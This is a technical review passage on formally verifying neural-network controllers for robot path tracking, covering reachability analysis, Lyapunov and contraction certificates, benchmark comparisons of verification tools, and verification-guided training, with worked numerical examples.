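The method's main weakness is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 101 grid points per variable, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives 10,201 points for two variables, more than 100 million for four and more than a trillion for six. A robot on a straight path at constant speed needs only two variables, d and θ. If the path bends and the speed and steering angle vary, the grid needs five variables (d, θ, speed, steering angle and position along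 the path) and about ten billion points.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the usual limit at five or six variables, with computing times of seconds to minutes. Gupta and Hwang are more optimistic because the software they used has handled ten. Each result applies to one set of constraints, so a new obstacle requires a new computation.

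A neural network can replace the grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses one for systems with up to 80 state variables and for a small race car with eight. But a network only approximates the value function, so it can give a positive value where the true one is negative, making an unsafe state look safe. The result is a proof of safety only with a bound on the network's error.

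### Checking one decision or the whole drive

Many tools that verify neural networks check single decisions without modeling the vehicle. The survey by Marzari and colleagues classifies verification methods by whether they cover one step or many, whether their guarantees are formal or probabilistic, and how strong those guarantees are. A sound method never classifies an unsafe policy as safe, and a complete method also reaches a definite answer in every case, given enough time.

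A check on a single decision might require that the delivery robot turns right whenever it is 0.8 m to the left of its path and heading left. A policy can pass this check and still break the 1 m limit. If the heading error is 30 degrees, even the tightest right turn at full speed (2 m radius) carries the robot another 0.27 m outwards, to 1.07 m. Every decision from the 0.8 m point on is correct, but the robot should have turned earlier.

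Tools for verifying single decisions are well developed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 50 problems based on adaptive cruise control. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 50, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. The weakest of the five entrants solved 19.

Some methods map all the states in which a policy makes an unsafe decision, so engineers can see where it needs more training. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to do this for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, while a probabilistic method found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

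Only three of the methods in the survey's overview table cover many steps, and only one of these, based on Lyapunov functions, gives a formal guarantee. Marzari and colleagues compare the running times of tools that check single decisions, but could not compare methods that check whole drives because the field has no standard benchmarks for them. They attribute the lack of benchmarks to the difficulty of modelling the vehicle, its uncertainties and requirements that extend over time.

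That finding needs some qualification, because a yearly competition sets shared closed-loop problems for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest round. Akinwande and colleagues used the 12 problems from the 2025 round to compare their own tool, CLIPPER, with five others. The table gives the time in seconds that four of the tools took to prove that the controller meets its requirements.

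| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 111 |
| Wheeled robot | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | no proof | 16,348 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | no proof | 20.0 | not supported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof | no proof | not supported |

The wheeled robot is the closest of these to a path tracker. It has fewer state variables than the cruise-control problem, but CLIPPER took about 160 times as long to verify it. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because CLIPPER describes each set by a box. When the robot turns, the set rotates, and a box around a rotated set is larger than the set. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box with twice its area. CORA uses zonotopes, which can rotate with the set, and was six times faster. But the computation it needs grows faster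 with the number of variables, and it failed on two larger problems that CLIPPER could handle.

### A small verified tracker for a large planner

Network size limits verification as much as the number of state variables does. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) puts the practical limit for closed-loop verification at a few hundred units. The paper seeks guarantees for generative planners, which draw a path from an image or a written instruction and often have millions of parameters.

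Nath and colleagues solve this by leaving the planner unverified. They treat one finished plan as a fixed list of points and use a separate network of at most 100 units to steer the vehicle along it. This tracker receives the differences between the vehicle's state and the next few points on the plan. It can stay small because the planner chooses the route and the tracker only corrects errors. They trained it by adjusting its weights to reduce the tracking error in a differentiable model of the vehicle, not by reinforcement learning, but the verification method would apply equally to a reinforcement-learning policy of the same size.

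A plan is verified by joining all the time steps of the drive into one large computation and applying linear bound propagation to the whole. This symbolic method, used in the worked example, avoids making a new box after every step. The result covers every starting state in a small box around the planned start and every disturbance up to a set size.

| Vehicle | State variables | Hidden units in tracker | Horizon | Time to verify |
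|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | not stated here | 16 | 100 steps, 10 s | 101 s |
| Planar quadcopter | 6 | 16 | 100 steps, 5 s | 123 s on average |
| Quadcopter in 3D | 12 | 16 | 100 steps, 5 s | 2,153 s |

The last of these took 36 minutes, with the starting box split into four parts. This result is consistent with every tool failing on the competition's 12-variable quadrotor, because the controllers, tasks and starting sets differ.

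Nath and colleagues also tested larger networks. As they added units, the tracker followed its plans more closely and the true reachable set shrank, but the computed set grew. For a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, the computed set grew without limit even though the simulated drives stayed close together. Sabaa and Emam's simulated car has a policy nearly as large, with two layers of 256 units. A larger policy may therefore be safer but harder to prove safe.

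Of 126 plans that one planner generated for the planar quadcopter, 78.5% were safe when the quadcopter executed them directly and 94.4% were safe when the tracker followed them. Because some plans were unsafe even with the tracker, Nath and colleagues build a library that contains only plans whose computed sets avoid all obstacles. The vehicle then follows the stored plan closest to the one the planner has just generated. Every drive from the verified starting box is safe if the model is accurate and the disturbances are as assumed.

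For comparison, a simulated wheeled robot used a learned safety filter, a network trained to override dangerous commands. Training enforced the safety condition only at sampled states, and just 46.4% of 1,000 simulated drives were safe.

The guarantee applies to trajectory tracking, where each point on the plan belongs to a particular time step, so a sidewalk robot that stops for a pedestrian leaves the computed set. It would then need a new verified plan from its current position, and verifying ten seconds of driving took 101 seconds.

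The check also covers only the end of each time step. At 1 m/s and ten steps a second, a robot can move at most 5 cm outwards and still return before the next check. An engineer can allow for this by requiring the computed set to stay within 0.95 m of the path instead of 1 m.

### Faster computation on graphics processors

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, made computing reachable sets fast enough to use while a robot is moving. They describe each set by a linear function of the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error. This keeps most of the link between variables, and every set uses the same amount of memory, so a graphics processor can compute many of them in parallel. The computation is also differentiable, so it can be used to calculate how a small change in the commands or the network's weights would change the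 size of the set.

They compared their tool with CROWN on a network model with three layers of 96 units, over ten steps and from 128 starting boxes. Their tool was about 100 times faster, and its sets were only slightly larger. On a quadrotor in continuous time, they compared it with immrax, which propagates intervals. The two tools took about the same time, but immrax returned infinitely large sets in up to 95% of cases.

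Splitting adds little computing time on such hardware. Cutting a starting box into eight parts reduced the volume of the computed set from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Using the derivatives to tighten the bounds reduced the volume further, to 18.2, but took 108 milliseconds.

The largest test was a swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, too many for a grid. Shen and Chou computed its reachable sets over 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in 0.2 seconds. Simulating 100,000 flights took 2.2 seconds, and the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the region those flights covered.

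Computing every possible deviation remains difficult over long horizons. For a single quadrotor with a neural-network controller, the computed set had 1.9 times the volume of the simulated one at the normal horizon and 18.6 times the volume when the horizon was five times as long. These ratios exclude the 42% of cases in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the ranges of the three tilt and turn angles into eight parts in total reduced the ratio from 18.6 to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

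Over short horizons, a robot can recompute the reachable sets as it moves. In one demonstration, a robot arm pushed a T-shaped object around a forbidden area, using the sets to replan about ten times a second. A path tracker could check the next second or two of its route the same way, although Shen and Chou did not test one.

### What a failed proof means

If the computed set lies entirely within the deviation limit, the model is safe at that step. If it lies entirely beyond the limit, every drive from the starting set violates the limit. When a proof fails, the set usually lies partly within the limit and partly beyond it. For example, with a limit of 1 m, the computed range of d might run from 0.7 m to 1.2 m. Either some drives exceed 1 m, or the robot never reaches any of the computed states beyond 1 m.

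In the worked example, the linked bound exceeds 1 m after 53 steps, although no drive deviates by more than 0.125 m. The competition's quadrotor is probably a similar case. Akinwande and colleagues count it among the controllers that meet their requirements, but none of the six tools could prove that it does.

An engineer can search for an actual violation to tell an unsafe controller from a loose bound. Nath and colleagues computed a reachable set that touched an obstacle, then simulated a million flights, of which seven ended in a collision. Those seven flights prove that a collision was possible. The overlap alone does not, although they present it as proof, because the reachable set is an over-approximation. At that collision rate, a smaller random test of 30,000 flights would probably have found no collisions (about an 81% chance).

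If the search finds no violation, the engineer can split the set further or use tighter bounds. Branch and bound alternates between splitting the set and computing bounds until it proves safety, finds a violation or runs out of time. No refinement could prove the delivery robot's fully trained policy safe on the square track, because the robot has already exceeded the limit there.

### From a few seconds to a whole trip

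A successful proof covers only its horizon, which was ten seconds or less in the tests by Nath and colleagues. A longer proof needs either tighter bounds or a reachable set that returns inside the starting set. In the worked example, the exact reachable set is back inside the starting box after 13 steps. The same argument then applies to every later block of 13 steps, so the robot stays within 0.125 m of a straight path for as long as it drives.

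The sets from those 13 steps together form an invariant set, which the closed loop never leaves once inside. Engineers can also find such sets with Lyapunov functions. On a real route, each bend pushes the robot outwards again, so the engineer must choose a starting box large enough to contain the reachable set at the end of every bend, but small enough that a robot starting anywhere in it stays within the limit on the next bend.

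## Can it be proved that the vehicle returns to the path?

In the last section's example, the reachability computation had to follow the robot for 13 steps before the set of reachable states fit back inside its starting box. A Lyapunov function can give the same kind of result without computing the motion step by step. It is a function V of the errors d and θ that is zero when the vehicle is on the path and aligned with it, is positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory.

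If an engineer finds such a function, the controller is stable, meaning that a vehicle starting near the path stays near it and its errors shrink to zero. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the controller brings the vehicle back to the path. Engineers usually can't compute that region exactly, so they look for a smaller set that provably lies inside it. They usually try the set of states where V ≤ ρ for some number ρ. If V falls everywhere in this set, the set is also invariant, because V would have to rise for a vehicle to leave it.

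### A worked example

Take the same robot on a straight path at 1 m/s, with the policy u = −d − 2θ, but let it adjust its turn rate continuously. For small heading errors,

rate of change of d = θ

rate of change of θ = −d − 2θ

The obvious first choice for V is d², but it fails. Its rate of change is 2dθ, which is positive whenever the robot is heading away from the path. V has to take the heading into account, and this function does:

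V = 1.5d² + dθ + 0.5θ²

Its rate of change is

(3d + θ) × θ + (d + θ) × (−d − 2θ) = −d² − θ²

This is negative unless both errors are zero, so every drive ends up on the path.

V also limits how far the robot strays on its way back to the path. It equals d² + 0.5(d + θ)², so d² can never be larger than V, and within the set V ≤ ρ the cross-track error never exceeds √ρ. Suppose the robot starts 0.5 m to the left of the path, heading 0.5 radians (29 degrees) further left. Then V is 0.75, and the robot stays within 0.87 m of the path. Solving the equations exactly gives a peak of 0.61 m. A start at 0.8 m and 0.8 radians has V = 1.92, which gives a bound of 1.39 m. This V therefore can't be used to prove that the robot stays within the 1 m limit from that start, although in this model its error peaks at 0.97 m.

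The rate of change also limits how long the robot can take to return. V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.58t), so from the first start the robot is guaranteed to be within 10 cm of the path after 7.5 seconds, though it gets there in a little under four.

The function d² + θ² gives a better bound on the deviation. Its rate of change is −4θ², which is never positive, so from the first start the robot stays within √0.5, or about 0.71 m, of the path. But this rate is zero whenever the robot is parallel to the path, so a further argument is needed to show that the robot doesn't keep driving alongside it. The best function for bounding the deviation may therefore not be the best for proving that the robot returns.

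In *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained one network as a Lyapunov-like function, to show that the system returns, and another as a barrier function, to show that it stays out of unsafe states. The barrier function is zero or less at every permitted start, is positive in every unsafe state, and cannot rise above zero along any motion from a permitted start. They trained both networks on sampled states of pendulums, cart-poles and drones. The training loss averages over the samples, so a comfortable margin at one state can offset a violation at another, and a loss of zero does not prove that the conditions hold at any particular state.

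### What the algebra takes for granted

The example treats the sideways speed as θ, though it is sin θ. This simplification matters little, because the same V still falls when the equation uses sin θ, for any heading error up to 2.9 radians.

The turn rate matters far more, and a useful certificate has to include the steering limit. At 0.5 m and 0.5 radians, the policy commands 1.5 radians per second, three times the delivery robot's maximum. Within the set V ≤ ρ, the largest command is 3√ρ, so the proof covers the delivery robot only for V up to about 0.027, where the robot is never more than 17 cm from the path. It may well return from further out, but the equations above no longer describe its motion there. From 0.8 m and 0.8 radians, even its tightest turn at full speed would carry it out to 1.41 m, so that start is unsafe for this robot.

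### Certificates for neural-network controllers

When the policy is a neural network, the rate of change of V is no longer a short formula. The verifier therefore bounds the network's output, as in the last section, and checks that the condition on V holds throughout a box of states.

Researchers compare such methods on a standard path-tracking problem. A vehicle with a wheelbase of 1 m drives at a constant 2 m/s around a circle of radius 10 m and can steer up to 0.84 radians either way. The controller acts every 0.05 s. The box covers cross-track errors within ±3 m and heading errors within ±3 radians. With a heading error of 3 radians, the vehicle faces almost backwards.

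The current way of stating the problem comes from Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. Earlier methods required V to fall at every state in the box and then took the largest set V < ρ that fitted inside it. That demands too much. A vehicle 3 m outside the circle and heading straight outwards leaves the box at the next step whatever the controller does, so there is no point in requiring V to fall there. Yang and colleagues require only that every state in the box meets at least one of two conditions:

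- V falls by a fixed fraction over the next step, and the next state is still in the box.
- V is already ρ or more.

The certified set consists of the states in the box with V < ρ. From any state in this set, the next state has a lower V and is still in the box, so it is also in the set. The set is therefore invariant, and every drive that starts in it converges to the path.

The edges of the box can cut off a set defined this way, which helps when there is a deviation limit. In the worked example, suppose the box ends at 1 m on either side of the path. The earlier method gives the set V ≤ 1. With the new conditions, ρ can rise to 1.5, because any state with d = 1 and V < 1.5 has a negative heading error, so the robot is already heading back. The certified area grows by 36%. The new conditions prove that a robot starting at 0.7 m and 0.7 radians, where V = 1.47, stays within 1 m, although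 the bound from V alone is √1.47, or 1.21 m. They do not prove this for a start at 0.8 m and 0.8 radians.

Yang and colleagues train the controller and V together, using violations found by a search that needs little compute, and run the full verifier once at the end (see the next section). For path tracking, the controller has four layers of 8 units, and verification took 39 seconds. Their certified set contains the sets from all three earlier methods they compared it with. Part of that advantage comes from the choice of box, since two of those methods searched only within a radius of 1.5 or 0.8 of the path.

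Each additional state variable makes the check harder. Checking a drone with six variables took 1.1 hours, and checking one that had to estimate its state from a distance sensor took 8.9 hours. Yang and colleagues name the number of variables as the main remaining obstacle.

The benchmark's result is also too weak for a sidewalk robot. The certified set reaches the edge of the box, so it guarantees only that the vehicle stays within 3 m of its path. An operator with a 1 m limit would have to shrink the box to ±1 m and obtain a new certificate.

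### Letting V rise for a few steps

Many good controllers have no simple function that falls at every step. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, therefore require only that a weighted average of V over the next few steps is lower than V now. For two steps on the path-tracking benchmark, their condition is roughly

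0.2 × V(next step) + 0.8 × V(step after) < V(now)

with a small extra margin. Since the average is below V(now), at least one of the two later values must be as well. The same reasoning then applies from that step on, so V still goes to zero in the end.

They trained a controller together with its V for each version of the condition and verified the results with α,β-CROWN. The box has an area of 36 metre-radians.

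| Steps in the condition | Weights | Certified area | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21.81 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 23.42 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 23.93 | 66% |

Using three steps instead of one enlarged the certified area by about 10%. For a pendulum, the same change more than doubled it. Verification takes longer with more steps because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state.

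The larger area has a drawback for safety, because the certified set is no longer invariant and the vehicle can leave it on its way back to the path. Under the two-step condition, V can rise almost fivefold in one step, provided it then drops far enough. Long and colleagues use a quadratic V for this benchmark, so the condition alone would allow the errors to more than double before they shrink. However, the proof also requires every intermediate step to stay in the ±3 box, so a limit of 3 m still holds.

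An engineer can recover an invariant set by keeping only the states for which

V(now) + 0.8 × V(next step) < ρ

From one step to the next, the sum V(now) + 0.8 × V(next step) changes by 0.2 × V(next step) + 0.8 × V(step after) − V(now), which is negative by the two-step condition. The resulting set is smaller than the certified one, but the vehicle never leaves it. Long and colleagues propose a similar sum in an appendix, with a weight below 0.2 in place of 0.8, but their sum can increase even when the two-step condition holds. For example, if V goes from 1 to 4 to 0.1, their sum rises from less than 1.8 to more than 4.

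The benchmark's heading equation, as Long and colleagues print it, omits the speed factor from the term for the turning of the path. At 2 m/s this halves the turning, as if the circle had a radius of 20 m. The omission may only be a misprint, but if the code given to the verifier has the same equation, the certificate is for this gentler bend.

### Policies from ordinary reinforcement learning

Long and colleagues trained the path-tracking controllers in that table directly to satisfy the Lyapunov condition, without reinforcement learning. In separate experiments, they took policies already trained with reinforcement learning and looked for a certificate.

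Reinforcement learning supplies a natural candidate for V, since many algorithms estimate the total discounted cost J that the policy will incur from each state. If c is the cost of the current step, then J(now) = c + γ J(next), and so

J(next) − J(now) = ((1 − γ) J(now) − c) / γ

Without discounting (γ = 1), J falls by exactly c at each step. With γ = 0.99, J rises whenever the current cost is less than 1% of J. For example, if the cost is |d|, a robot that is on the path but pointing 30 degrees away from it has zero cost now and much larger costs later, so J rises as it drives off the path.

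Long and colleagues show how much a correction and a multi-step condition can help on a one-variable system, x(next) = 2x + u with cost x² + u². The optimal policy stabilises this system whenever γ is above 1/3. Adding a quadratic term to J gives an ordinary Lyapunov function, but the guarantee in the source they cite for this method holds only for γ above 0.81. The two-step condition lowers that threshold to 0.62, and more steps bring it closer to 1/3.

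For the reinforcement-learning policies, they added a correction network to J and used another network to set the weights. They used 15 steps for a pendulum and 20 for a cart that has to swing up a pole. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled states of the pendulum and all 1,000,000 of the cart, for every policy they tested. They left out one PPO policy for the cart because it failed to balance the pole from some starting states.

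These checks are tests, so the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the condition fails on less than 0.03% of the pendulum's states and less than 0.0003% of the cart's. A Lyapunov proof needs the condition to hold at every state, because the policy could get stuck even in a tiny region where it fails. The checks also skip a small region around the target, since reinforcement-learning policies often settle near the target rather than on it. For a path tracker, this might mean driving a few centimetres to one side, which would usually be harmless.

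The formally verified controllers were designed to be verifiable, while the ordinary reinforcement-learning policies passed only a sampled check, on tasks other than path tracking. Long and colleagues say that formally verifying a policy, its certificate and the learned weights together is still too demanding for existing tools. One reason is network size, which also makes reachable sets hard to compute. The benchmark's path tracker is small, with only about 250 adjustable weights.

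An earlier method, from Yin, Seiler and Arcak's *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020), gives proofs for networks that are already trained. It bounds each unit's output between two straight lines. For example, a common type of unit outputs tanh(z), which lies between 0.76z and z when z is between −1 and 1. Each pair of lines gives a quadratic inequality. A solver then searches for a quadratic function V that decreases for all outputs the inequalities allow. If it finds one, the ellipse V ≤ 1 is invariant and lies in the region of attraction.

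The lines are tighter when z has a smaller range, but the ellipse must then be small enough to keep z in that range, so the engineer has to try several ranges to find the largest ellipse. The vehicle model has to be linear, apart from deviations that the engineer can bound in a similar way. Yin and colleagues applied the method to a pendulum controller trained by reinforcement learning, with two layers of 32 units, and to a neural network that steers a car. The car's steering actuator does not respond exactly as modelled. The car model has four state variables, the two errors and their rates of change. Including the rates makes it more realistic than the benchmark, which has only two variables, because a car at speed keeps drifting and rotating for a moment after the wheels straighten.

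### Turning a tracking bound into a margin for the planner

The Lyapunov condition can allow for the bends of a real route by requiring V to fall only when it is above some level.

Suppose the delivery robot's path has no bend tighter than a radius of 12.5 m. At 1 m/s, the direction of the path then changes by at most 0.08 radians per second. The policy −d − 2θ does not anticipate bends, so this change acts as a disturbance w, and the rate of change of V becomes

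−d² − θ² + (d + θ) w

This can be positive close to the path, but it is negative whenever V is above about 0.021. A robot that starts on the path therefore never leaves the set V ≤ 0.021 and stays within 0.15 m of the path. The true maximum distance is about 0.08 m. In that set the policy never commands a turn rate above 0.5 radians per second, so the proof also holds for the delivery robot's actual turn limit.

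The planner can use the 0.15 m as a safety margin. If the robot's centre has to stay within 1 m of the middle of the sidewalk, the planner can draw the path anywhere within 0.85 m of the middle. It must also keep the bends gentle, because a right-angled corner changes the path's direction all at once, which puts the robot outside the invariant set.

In *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) learn such bounds for more complicated vehicles. The planner uses a simple model, such as a point that can move in any direction, and the tracking controller has to make the real vehicle follow the plan. They train two networks, one for the controller and one for V, along with an ellipse that contains the set V ≤ 1. V must fall whenever it is 1 or more, for every command the planner may give and every disturbance of a permitted size. Training also shrinks the ellipse,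 since a smaller ellipse leaves the planner more room.

The bound applies to the distance between the vehicle and the planner's moving reference point. It also limits the cross-track error, because the nearest point on the path can't be further away than the reference point. The proof covers all permitted planner commands, so the planner can change the plan during the drive. Nath and colleagues, by contrast, had to verify each finished plan separately.

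Li and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car with four state variables, a more detailed car model that includes tyre forces, and a quadrotor with ten variables in winds of up to 0.1 m/s. For the quadrotor, they enlarged each obstacle by the tracking bound and planned around the enlarged shapes. The simulated quadrotor stayed within its bound and did not hit any obstacles.

Their controllers learned partly by imitating model predictive control, not by reinforcement learning, though the condition on V would apply to any controller. It is less clear how firm the certificates are, because the solver that checks them searches only a chosen range of errors, to a set numerical precision. For the detailed car model, Li and colleagues report that training with the solver substantially reduced the share of random samples that violated the conditions. They do not report that the share reached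 zero, and a single violation on the boundary of the set could let the vehicle leave it.

### Bounding the distance between trajectories

A Lyapunov function derived for a straight line or a circle has to be reworked for a path of another shape. Contraction methods avoid this by comparing trajectories. A closed loop is contracting if any two trajectories that follow the same reference approach each other at an exponential rate. If the vehicle is physically able to drive the planned trajectory, that trajectory is one of them, so the vehicle converges to it whatever the shape of the path.

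The proof uses a matrix M that weights the errors, much as the coefficients 1.5, 1 and 0.5 do in the worked example. If M stretches squared distances by factors between m₁ and m₂, then

distance at time t ≤ √(m₂/m₁) × distance at the start × e^(−λt)

where λ is the contraction rate. The square root allows for an initial overshoot. In the worked example it is 2.4 and λ is 0.29.

Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, bring this idea into the reward. One network learns to produce M, using an approximate model of the vehicle, and PPO trains the policy with the reward

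1 / (1 + e·M·e)

where e·M·e is the squared tracking error as weighted by M. Cho and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for this reward converges to the reference trajectory for any discount factor, if some contracting policy exists.

To see why, let the cost c be one minus the reward, and suppose some policy can multiply c by a factor ρ < 1 at every step. The optimal policy's total discounted cost J is then at most c + γρc + γ²ρ²c + …, which equals c / (1 − γρ). Combining this with J(now) = c + γ J(next) gives J(next) ≤ ρ J(now), so in this case J is a Lyapunov function despite the discounting.

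The argument works only if some policy can reduce the cost at every step. No policy can do this with the plain cost d² + θ², because a robot driving parallel to its path must first turn towards it, which raises θ² before d² begins to fall. A suitable M adds a term in dθ, so that turning towards the path lowers the cost immediately.

The theorem assumes an optimal policy, and PPO finds only an approximate one. The network that produces M also learns from sampled states, so nothing guarantees that its matrices satisfy the contraction conditions everywhere. Even with an optimal policy and a valid M everywhere, the guarantee would permit a tenfold overshoot, because Cho and colleagues let M range from 0.1 to 10. A vehicle that starts 10 cm from its trajectory could stray a metre, and at their target rate of λ = 0.5 the bound would take 4.6 seconds to return to 10 cm. They also prove that the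 weighted error shrinks from the first step if γ is small enough. At their target rate and ten commands a second, γ would have to be below about 0.1, but they trained with 0.99.

Cho and colleagues tested their method in simulation and scored each drive by adding up the error relative to its starting value, adjusted for the length of the drive. A simulated car scored 1.07 with their method and 1.56 with ordinary PPO (lower is better). An earlier method, which trains the policy directly on the contraction conditions without a reward, scored 1.06. When the vehicle model was built from a smaller, narrower dataset, the earlier method's score rose to 10.8, while theirs rose only to 1.47. They suggest that their score rose less because their policy depends on the model only through the reward.

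These scores are sums over a drive, so they do not determine the largest deviation. The paper's statistical guarantee does not limit it either. The guarantee bounds a quantity calculated by taking the square root of the summed squared errors and then dividing by the number of steps. If the error stays bounded, this quantity goes to zero as the drive gets longer, even if the vehicle stays 2 m from its path the whole way.

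## Can verification guide the training itself?

Engineers usually stop training when the reward levels off, although the safety of Leng and colleagues' race car was still changing at that point. They could instead stop when a verifier proves that the policy stays within its deviation limit. This has worked on small problems. In 2026, researchers used verifiers to end the training of a safety certificate for a path-following model car and to repair cruise controllers that had crashed in up to a third of test drives. But training may go on indefinitely without producing anything the verifier accepts.

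### The loop step by step

The usual method is counterexample-guided training:

1. Train the policy.
2. Ask the verifier whether every drive from a chosen set of starting states stays within the limit.
3. If the verifier proves this, stop.
4. If it finds a counterexample, a start from which the vehicle exceeds the limit, add that start to the training data or add a penalty for the violation to the loss, the quantity that training reduces.
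5. Train again and go back to step 2.

The robot again follows a straight path at 1 m/s, with the policy u = −d − kθ and no limit on the turn rate. Training can adjust k. The robot starts within 0.5 m of the path and within 0.5 radians of its direction, and the deviation limit is 0.6 m. With k = 2, the verifier finds that a robot starting 0.5 m to the left and heading 0.5 radians further left reaches 0.607 m. Training on this start raises k to 2.5, which lowers the peak to 0.595 m. No other permitted start takes the robot further from the path, so the verifier accepts the policy. However, the robot now takes almost a second longer to get back within 10 cm of the path.

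Full verification in every round would take too long for most networks, so Yang and colleagues relied on a quick search for violations until the end. Such a search may miss a violation, so it cannot replace the verifier, and random sampling is even weaker. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) points out that most machine learning tolerates a few errors on test data, while a proof requires the condition to hold at every state. Adversarial training, which reduced the largest errors of the fixed-wing aircraft, also concentrates on hard cases, but it provides no proof, so the engineer cannot tell from it when to stop.

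A safety proof for a policy also stays valid no matter how many earlier policies failed verification. If an engineer instead retrains until a policy completes 1,000 test drives without a failure, the engineer needs new drives to bound the risk, because the original ones were used to select the policy. The same applies to any checkpoint chosen by its test results.

### Why the loop may never end

For some starting sets, no safe policy exists. The delivery robot at full speed can't stay within 1 m of its path if it starts 0.8 m away with its heading angled 0.8 radians outward. If the starting set includes this state, the verifier will reject every policy, and the engineer has to shrink the set or slow the robot down.

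The opposite problem arises when a policy is safe but the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it, which leaves no real counterexample to train on. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, address this by putting the verifier's bounds into the loss. In each round, they compute boxes that contain every state the vehicle can reach, then adjust the network to shrink the boxes, move them towards the goal and keep them off the obstacles. They trained two policies for a simulated wheeled robot, one with a high weight on small boxes and one with a low weight. The two drove almost identically, but the high-weight policy had much tighter boxes, so a fast verifier could prove more about it.

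Chaudhury and colleagues also penalized any change in the boxes late in the drive. This produced an invariant set around the goal, but a rather large one, 5.5 units long for a goal 1 unit wide. All these terms are penalties that training can trade against one another, and they acknowledge that the finished policy may still miss its requirements.

Safety is harder to prove over longer time horizons. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) start with a short horizon and lengthen it as training succeeds. They also train separate controllers for different starting states when one controller can't cover them all. On five control problems, they proved safety over horizons up to about ten times as long as earlier methods did, and the reward stayed high.

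Even when a safe policy exists and the verifier is exact, unhelpful counterexamples can keep the loop running forever. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives a simple example. A model has a single weight w, which must be at least x for every x between 0 and 1. Each round raises w just enough to fix the latest counterexample. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, the repair is complete after one round. If it instead stops at the first violation it finds, it might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, always below 1/2, so w approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

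Boetius and colleagues prove that the repair loop ends for linear models and single neurons if the verifier always returns the worst violation. For whole neural networks on a bounded set of inputs, which is the usual case in control, nobody knows whether it always ends. In their experiments it mostly ended, even with verifiers that stop at the first violation. On the larger networks, repair usually finished sooner with those verifiers because finding the worst violation took so long. But these experiments concerned single outputs of a network, whereas in a closed loop, changing one command also changes which states come next.

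### Four places for the verifier

Four recent studies use verification at different stages. Xu and colleagues compute safe sets along a planned trajectory before training the network that tracks it. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies the controller after training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training and verification, and uses the verifier's result to decide when to stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) changes a trained controller only where verification fails.

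| Study | Task | Violations | Comparison | Final guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Car tracks a trajectory past obstacles | 0 in 3,000 drives | No rate given | Statistical |
| He and colleagues | Robot drives to goals among obstacles | 1.7% of drives | 4–36% with six other algorithms | Test results, with proved bounds on single commands |
| Clement and colleagues | Model car follows a path past obstacles | 0 in 5 drives | 5 in 5 with pure pursuit | Proof for a learned model of the car |
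| Kresse and colleagues | Car keeps its distance from the car ahead | 0% after repair | 12–33% before repair | Proof for the equations of motion |

The violation rates come from simulation and aren't comparable across rows because the tasks differ. None of the studies reports cross-track error both with and without verification, so readers have to use other figures to judge how much the guarantees reduce tracking accuracy.

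### Safe sets before training, checks after it

The sets of Xu and colleagues come with a proof that, from any state in one set, some permitted command takes the car into the next set despite disturbances. The network is trained to find such a command. Its loss grows with the distance between the car's next state and the centre of the next set, and rises steeply if the car misses the set. Training ends when the error on held-out states stops improving, so the verifier isn't used to decide when to stop.

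Afterwards, they simulated 1,000 drives for each of three planned trajectories. Every drive avoided the obstacles and reached the target, even though the disturbances were up to three times as large as those in their original problem. Conformal prediction then gives a 99.9% probability that one more drive will succeed. At 95% confidence, however, 1,000 successful drives show only that this particular controller fails less than 0.3% of the time.

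They consider a formal proof impractical for tracking because reachability tools can't handle so many time steps. That objection seems weaker here than usual, because a verifier would only have to show that the network takes every state in each set into the next set. Each check would cover a single step, so the over-approximation would not build up along the drive, and the checks together would prove the whole drive safe.

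The network doesn't seem to have lost tracking accuracy, since the simulated drives converged towards the planned trajectory. In one comparison, the car started outside the first safe set, where an earlier controller that computes its commands from the same sets found no valid command. The network still brought the car to the target, but this was tested from only one such starting point.

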